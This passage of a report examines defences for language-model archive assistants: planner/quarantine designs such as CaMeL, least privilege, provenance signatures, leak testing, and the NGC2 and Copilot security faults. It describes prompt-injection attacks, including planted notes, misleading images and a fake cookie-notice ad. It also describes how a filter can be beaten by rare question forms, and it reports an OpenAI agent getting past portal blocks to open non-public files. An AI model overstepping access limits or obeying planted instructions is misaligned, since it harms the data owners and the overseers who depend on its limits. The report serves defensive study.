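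CaMeL's tags can also fail to mark secret information. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL changes a value's tag only if the program runs the line that changes the value. Suppose a program starts with the value "yes" and changes it to "no" if Friday's secret report doesn't mention the *Orsa*. If the report does mention her, the program skips that line, and the value stays "yes" and keeps its open tag, even though it now reveals that the report mentions her.

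They wrote a programming language, LLMbda, with a machine-checked proof that its labels also cover such indirect leaks. An agent in this language, Randori, completed 36 of the 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies. Only two of 1,296 attacks on it succeeded across all three models. Both involved the same task, in which the user told the agent to make a payment described in a file whose contents the attacker had replaced. Randori's planner can approve the use of an untrusted file in advance, and it had approved this one. Without that option, the system blocked the attack but completed fewer ordinary tasks. The proof assumes that developers label their sources correctly.

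*CaMeLoT*, whose authors include researchers at Norway's defence research establishment, checks the planner's program earlier, before any tool runs. It converts the program into a map of its possible paths and tests each one against rules, such as one requiring an officer's approval before anything leaves the archive. If a path breaks a rule, the planner gets that path as an example and tries again. Because the map includes some paths that could never occur, the check can reject safe programs.

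*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer from screenshots. The planner writes a branch for each thing it predicts could appear on the screen, and a quarantined vision model identifies which branch applies. The design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Text in an image can't add a step to the plan, but a misleading image can make the agent take the wrong branch. In one attack, the agent clicked on an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice. Painting the name *Orsa* on another ship could mislead an archive assistant in the same way.

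### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving a program only the rights its task requires. For the harbour question, the assistant would log in with the analyst's rights, so the database would hide the same rows from both. It could read records but not change them, its searches would cover only this harbour and this week, and its access would end once it had answered. Without the limits on place and time, a hijacked assistant could search everything the analyst may see.

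A language model can also write the limits. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) describes Progent, which derives a policy from the user's request and enforces it on later tool calls. In the *SecureClaw* comparison, Progent completed 59 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, about twice as many as CaMeL, but at least 20 of the 629 attacks succeeded. An attack can succeed if it uses a tool that the task also needs. An agency could have people write the limits in advance for common questions about an archive.

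*Bounded Agents* (2026) tests such limits by assuming that the attacker already controls the model. After the agent's first legitimate tool call, the test software inserts the attacker's call directly, so the result depends mainly on the limits and hardly at all on how well the model resists planted instructions.

An agent can also exceed its access rights without any planted instruction. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that on 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got around blocks on an Australian Medicare statistics portal and opened non-public files.

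### Room for open-ended analysis

The main objection to these designs is that analysts often don't know their next question until they have seen a record. A company named in Friday's report might lead them to the tugs and then to a second ship, and nobody could write that plan in advance. The benchmark scores support this objection, because the tasks these designs fail are often those where each step depends on the last.

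One reply is that restrictions mainly need to cover actions. Costa and colleagues treat model queries and answers to the user as harmless and check only tool calls. An assistant that can search and read but has no tools to change or send anything could follow the trail from the report to the second ship with few restrictions. If the analyst then wants to redirect a satellite or share the findings, they can make a new request, which the planner can trust because it comes from the analyst.

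This works if such requests are rare. Costa and colleagues warn that people get tired of confirming many actions, and a tired analyst may approve an action prompted by a planted note. Stronger models should also lose fewer tasks, as they did in the tests of CaMeL and FIDES.

The reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because a note that the assistant reads can still steer its later searches or make it omit what it found. An agency could accept that risk when an analyst is looking for leads, then recheck the important findings with a fixed plan. For routine questions such as the one about the *Orsa*, a fixed plan has few drawbacks and should be the default.

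### False records and proof of origin

None of these designs protects against a false record that contains no instruction. The quarantined model would accurately report the supplier's false claim that the *Orsa* left on Thursday, and doing so would violate no policy.

Labels can at least show where the claim came from. In FIDES, the trust label can list everyone who might have written a piece of data. An answer could then show that the only source for the departure is one supplier's remark, while video from the agency's own drone shows the ship at its berth that day. If three feeds from the same supplier repeated the claim, the labels would show a single origin.

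This only helps if the stated origin is genuine. Costa and colleagues note that mail servers can authenticate a sender's address. A digital signature can similarly authenticate a record. The drone's computer calculates a short fingerprint of the video, its time and its position, and signs the fingerprint with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed the record and that nobody has changed it since. An attacker without the secret key couldn't add a forged drone video or alter a real one unnoticed.

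A signature doesn't show that a record is true. The supplier can sign a false remark, and the drone will sign a video of a decoy just as it signs one of the real *Orsa*. A signed image can also contain a planted instruction, such as one painted on a roof. The system should therefore treat any text in an image as untrusted, even when the camera belongs to the agency.

Signatures also need to cover what software makes from a record. If a program writes a description of a video, it should sign the description together with a reference to the original. Otherwise, an attacker could replace the description without changing the video. Older records may have no signature, and ships' AIS signals don't carry one. An agency could lose much of its archive by excluding every unsigned record, so it would do better to keep unsigned records and mark their origin as unverified.

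## How are these systems tested and approved, and what did the checks miss?

An agency has to test the whole system before people rely on it, because a filter only works if the finished system applies it. One of the few public accounts of such a check is an internal US Army memo of 5 September 2025. It concerns an early prototype of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a platform that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders.

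The memo covers the platform's security, not a language model that answers questions. But an assistant that searches such a platform depends on its access rules, logs and software, so the same faults would affect the assistant's answers.

### The Army's memo and the replies

Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote in the memo that "we cannot control who sees what" and that the Army also couldn't see what users were doing or verify that the software was secure. According to *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*, a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, any authorised user could open all applications and data, whatever their clearance or need to know, and the system kept no log of what they did. It also hosted outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 serious flaws in its code,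 and three others each had more than 200 that still needed assessment.

Chiulli concluded that an adversary could probably gain lasting, undetectable access to the system, and that the Army should treat it as "very high risk". In the memo, Chiulli also blamed "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without real oversight, according to Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

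Anduril, the defence company that led the work, called the memo an outdated snapshot and said it had already dealt with the concerns as part of normal development. Palantir, one of its partners, said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in the Palantir platform. Even if that is true, it doesn't answer the complaint about access, because a platform without vulnerabilities still lets every user see all the data if nobody has set permissions.

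The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, said the memo had helped the service rank and reduce the risks, and Collins (2025) reported that the Army had resolved them. At a conference that month, however, Lieutenant General Jeth Rey was still asking how to get attribute-based access control and how to label data so that it stays protected as it moves, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2*. The Army may have fixed the prototype's worst faults by then, but it evidently hadn't finished a general solution for access control and data labeling.

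### NGC2 in 2026

The Army continued the program after the memo, and in June 2026 it chose a common data layer led by Anduril with Palantir and Raft. The U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026) also reports that an exercise in May had included cyberattacks based on real threats. About 10,000 soldiers then took part in a ten-day test in the Mojave Desert (DefenseScoop, 2026). At the end of July the Army announced that NGC2 was ready to spread across the force, although the general whose division tested it called it "functional but not optimized" (both quoted in DVIDS's *Army leaders*).

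Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) gives the fullest public account of the security work since the memo. NGC2 now combines more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Officials said every application goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before it enters the system, and scanning continues during use. The Army's cyber command has also assessed the platform's defences alongside the exercises. In one test, monitoring software detected unusual behaviour in an application and isolated it automatically. Axios doesn't report whether an attacker had compromised the application, so this could have been a real attack or a false alarm.

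These statements mainly address the complaint about software. They give much less detail on whether a user can now open records above their clearance, or whether the Army can trace what each user did. *Army Modernization* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, examines costs and schedules, so it doesn't resolve these questions either. It does mention that an Army evaluation of an exercise in January and February 2026 listed a review of system vulnerabilities among the aims of future tests.

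Meanwhile, the system is growing. *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a corps based at Fort Hood was receiving the basic version in September. *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (Ceder, 2026) reports that the Army awarded nine companies contracts worth $93.6 million in October to build more applications. The code flaws counted in Chiulli's memo were in outside applications, so each new application adds to the work of checking.

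### Testing who can see what

An agency can test access by asking the same questions from accounts with different clearances and counting the answers that draw on a forbidden record. For the question about the *Orsa*'s days at berth 4, the results would look like this:

| Test account | Right answer | Sign of a leak | Sign of too much blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clearance | Monday, Wednesday | Thursday, Friday or "Wednesday night" | Monday or Wednesday missing |
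| Secret | Monday, Wednesday, Thursday | Friday | Thursday missing |
| Top Secret | Monday, Wednesday, Thursday, Friday | None possible in this archive | Friday missing |

"Wednesday night" is a leak because only the Secret radar image shows the ship at that hour. A tester who compared only the days would miss the leak. The last column is necessary because a system could avoid all leaks by refusing every question.

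Leaks are easier to recognise if testers work on a copy of the archive and add a unique invented detail to each restricted record. For example, one report could name a tug that appears nowhere else. If that name turns up in an answer to a user without clearance, the testers know which record leaked. A stricter test counts the records in the model's prompt that the user isn't cleared to see, even if the answer doesn't repeat them, because a record left out of one answer may appear in a later one.

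Testing every possible account is impractical. Four levels and ten compartments give 4,096 possible labels, but 13 accounts cover the most likely mistakes. Ten have a Top Secret clearance and each lack a different compartment. The other three have every compartment, but their clearances are one level too low for Confidential, Secret and Top Secret records respectively. If the software fails to check a compartment, the account without that compartment will reveal the fault. These tests could still miss faults that occur only with unusual combinations.

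### What a clean result proves

Suppose a fraction $p$ of questions causes a leak, and a tester asks $n$ questions chosen independently from the same mix that users ask. The chance of seeing no leak is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A run of 300 tests without a leak can't rule out a leak rate of up to about 1%, though the true rate may well be zero. If the rate were higher than that, a run with no leaks would happen less than 5% of the time. On a system that answers 10,000 questions a day, a 1% rate would mean 100 leaks a day.

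| Clean tests | Upper bound on the leak rate | Possible leaks a day at 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

To bring the bound down to one leak a year, the tester would need about 11 million tests without a leak. That is feasible only if software submits the questions and checks the results.

A single leak in 300 tests raises the bound to about 1.6%. The developers would presumably fix the fault, but the tester would then have to restart the count, because the other 299 results came from the old version.

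The tests must also be independent. If the tester writes 30 questions and has a language model reword each one ten times, the rewordings of a question will tend to pass or fail together. In the worst case, the 300 rewordings count as only 30 tests, and the bound is about 10%. Results on 300 questions about harbours are also weak evidence of how well the system answers questions about airfields.

### Why the bound fails against attackers

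An attacker looks for a rare question that gets past the filter and then keeps asking it. Suppose a filter fails only when a user asks for the answer as a list of map coordinates, and one ordinary question in 50,000 has that form. A run of 300 random tests would miss the fault 99.4% of the time. An attacker who discovers it can ask for coordinates in every question, so their leak rate is 100% and the 3/n bound doesn't apply to them.

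Agencies therefore also use red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker. No formula like 3/n applies to a clean result, which shows only that these testers failed with the methods, access and time they had. The choice of method can matter a lot, as the *LeakDojo* attacks on DeepSeek-V3 showed. A red-team report should state what the team tried and for how long, as well as whether it succeeded.

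Part of the problem disappears if ordinary software checks labels before the search. The wording of a question can't change how two labels compare, so the tester can leave out the language model and run the comparison for every record in the archive instead of a sample. With a million records and the 13 test accounts, a computer can quickly finish the 13 million comparisons. Wrong labels, stored answers and totals over hidden records still need separate tests.

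### Can the log reconstruct an answer?

The missing logs that Chiulli complained about also affect the other two problems. Without a log, the Army couldn't know whether anyone had used the open access to read something they shouldn't have, so a statement that no leak is known would be weak evidence that none had happened.

An investigator needs to be able to trace each answer from the user to the records, so an archive assistant has to log more than who logged in and when. The log needs the user's access rights at the time, the question, the query the model wrote, the filter that applied, the records returned with their labels, and the text that went into the prompt. It should also store the version numbers of the model and the search software, and the answer, because a language model may word it differently on a second run.

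To check the log, a tester can pick 100 past answers at random and give their log entries to someone who hasn't seen the records behind them. For the three-day answer about the *Orsa*, that person should be able to name both satellite images, the radar image and the drone video. If Thursday's video was open when the user asked and an official raised it to Secret the next day, the log should show that the answer was permitted at the time. A log that stores only a link to the record would show the new label, and the user would seem to have broken the rules.

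Software can also use the log to check all 10,000 real questions a day, comparing the labels of the records in each prompt with the clearance of the user who asked. This finds the fault after it has happened, but it doesn't depend on a tester guessing the right question.

Logs also create risks. A log that contains Friday's report is itself Top Secret, and the staff who maintain the system may not be cleared to read it. An insider who can edit the log can hide what they did, so its entries should go to a separate computer that can add to the log but not change it. To test whether anyone is watching, a tester can copy several hundred records through an ordinary account and time how long it takes someone to ask why.

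### Code review and repeated tests

Code scans look for known kinds of mistakes, such as a program that accepts a password without checking it. They would have found at least some of the flaws in NGC2's outside applications. They can't show how a language model will respond to a note planted in a record, because that behaviour isn't written in the code, so red-teamers have to test it by planting notes themselves.

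Both kinds of test go out of date with each update. A new model may follow planted instructions that the old one ignored, and a new index may use a different filter. If each update had an independent 1% chance of breaking an access check, at least one of 50 updates would do so about 40% of the time. NGC2 has more than 40 applications, so it could reach 50 updates quickly. Major General Patrick Ellis told Axios that taking the system apart for security scans at the end "would take forever", which is a good reason to scan throughout.

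Continuous code scanning doesn't replace repeated access tests. A practical way to test access is to keep a set of questions with known answers for each test account and run it before every update goes live. The agency should add new questions regularly, since developers will otherwise tune the system to the old ones.

### The Copilot fault

A fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the office assistant, shows how a simple check can fail unnoticed. Organisations can set a rule that stops Copilot from processing e-mails and files labelled "confidential". In early 2026, Copilot Chat failed to apply the rule to messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders, and could use their contents in its answers.

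Customers first reported the problem on 21 January, according to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). In its service notice of 3 February, Microsoft attributed the problem to a "code issue". TechInformed (2026) reported that Microsoft's fix had reached most affected customers by 20 February, but that the public notices didn't include the number of customers affected or when the fault began.

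ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* quotes Microsoft as saying that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren’t already authorized to see". The messages were the user's own drafts and sent mail. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* argues that this misses the point, because the organisations had forbidden the AI itself to process these messages.

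Both statements are accurate, but the objection matters more for a classified archive. An organisation can have good reasons to keep a record from a model even when the user is allowed to read it. A planted instruction could make the model send the record out, as in EchoLeak. A summary can also lose its source's label, and the user may then paste the summary somewhere less protected.

The access test described above wouldn't have caught this fault, because every user was cleared to read the mail. A tester would also have needed records that the user may read but the AI may not, and the location of those records would have mattered more than the number of tests. One labelled message in Sent Items might have been enough to reveal the fault, which thousands of questions about the inbox would have missed. Office365ITPros makes a similar criticism, noting that Sent Items was an obvious place to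 check because confidential messages naturally end up there.

After the fix, Office365ITPros sent a labelled message about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about it. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose its content. That reply is helpful to a user asking about their own e-mail, but in an archive with records the user isn't allowed to see, it would confirm that a hidden record exists, so testers should count it as a leak.

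### What the rules require in 2026

Before a Pentagon system goes into use, an authorising official weighs its remaining risks and decides whether to accept them. Chiulli had this role for the NGC2 prototype. The decision depends on judgment rather than a pass mark, which helps explain how exercises could continue with a system that one official had rated "very high risk".

The rules for such decisions are changing. On 12 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on the cybersecurity of national security systems, the government's term for systems that handle classified or military information. The memorandum replaces directives from 1990 and 2022, gives the NSA more authority and re-establishes the committee that sets these systems' security standards, according to HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems* (2026).

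A week earlier, Trump had signed a separate memorandum on AI in national security, NSPM-11. It gave the same committee and the White House budget office 90 days, until 3 September, to issue a policy for AI in these systems. It also called for a plan that includes a test range for national-security AI, if Congress provides the money. MeriTalk's *White House Orders AI Push Across National Security Agencies* reports that agencies had 120 days to revise their purchasing so that they can quickly bring in new models from several vendors. Agencies will have to repeat their tests more often as they replace models faster.

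According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), agencies must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or modify an AI system without prior approval if American forces depend on it. If an agency runs its tests as part of that approval, a vendor can't change a model without a new check. The approval step could also delay an urgent security fix.

NSPM-11 replaced a Biden administration memorandum that came with a framework of concrete steps for protecting rights and banned some uses of AI. The privacy group EPIC argues that the new memorandum calls for agencies to respect the law but gives them little guidance on how. EPIC is concerned with civil liberties, not search quality, but vague requirements cause a similar problem for testers, who can't test whether a system is "reliable" until someone decides which error rate is acceptable and for which users.

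The standards institute NIST is working on more specific guidance. In August 2025 it proposed a series of control overlays for AI, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of system. One is for organisations that use a language model as an assistant. Such an overlay can list the controls an agency should have, such as logging, but the agency still has to measure whether they work on its own archive.

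### BENGAL

IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research organisation, has a program called BENGAL (Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations) that studies the weaknesses of language models. Its topics are close to the problems of archive search: unsupported statements in answers, users who combine harmless facts to work out sensitive ones, and sources that are biased, incomplete or poisoned.

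IARPA's *BENGAL* names four universities and IBM as the research teams. They are to deliver working prototypes, which Los Alamos National Laboratory and other partners test and evaluate. IARPA's original plan, *Using BENGAL to Reveal Large Language Models’ Stripes* (2023), described two 12-month phases, with the second dependent on the success of the first.

IARPA describes BENGAL as a two-year effort that begins in 2026, but Hansen (2024) reported that it had already begun in 2024. No results appear to be public. BENGAL is a research program and doesn't approve systems for use, so it can't replace agencies' own tests, even if its prototypes work well.

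### Do analysts check the records?

Officials such as the NSA's deputy director often name human review as the last safeguard, but there appear to be no public figures on how often intelligence analysts open the records an AI answer cites.

Before the Minab school strike, commanders reportedly set aside alerts about old information. This evidence is indirect, since the accounts don't mention anyone querying a language model, but it suggests that people under time pressure may skip a check even when the software prompts them to make it.

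One small counterexample comes from the NGC2 exercise in the Mojave, where Axios reports that some soldiers kept whiteboard maps as a backup for their new tablets. They did so because they were still learning to use the tablets, so the habit may disappear with practice.

Even fairly careful review can miss most errors. Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 claims, 20 of which its records don't support. If analysts open the records for one claim in ten and notice four out of five of the errors they check, they will catch fewer than two of the 20 on average. Analysts may also become less careful when errors are this rare, because nearly every check finds nothing wrong.

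An agency can measure this by using the log to count how many cited records users open. But users can open a record without checking it, so a training exercise with planted mistakes would be more informative. One planted answer might place the *Orsa* at berth 4 on Tuesday and cite the image in which cloud hides the berth. The share of analysts who object directly measures how much protection human review provides.

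If the share is low, asking people to be more careful probably won't be enough. The software could display the cloudy image beside the claim, or require a second person to confirm the records before a claim goes into a target file. Both take time, and if Transcom had someone check every movement in its morning summary, it would lose much of the time the summary saves. It makes more sense to check all the evidence for the few claims that could lead to a strike, and for a random sample of the rest.
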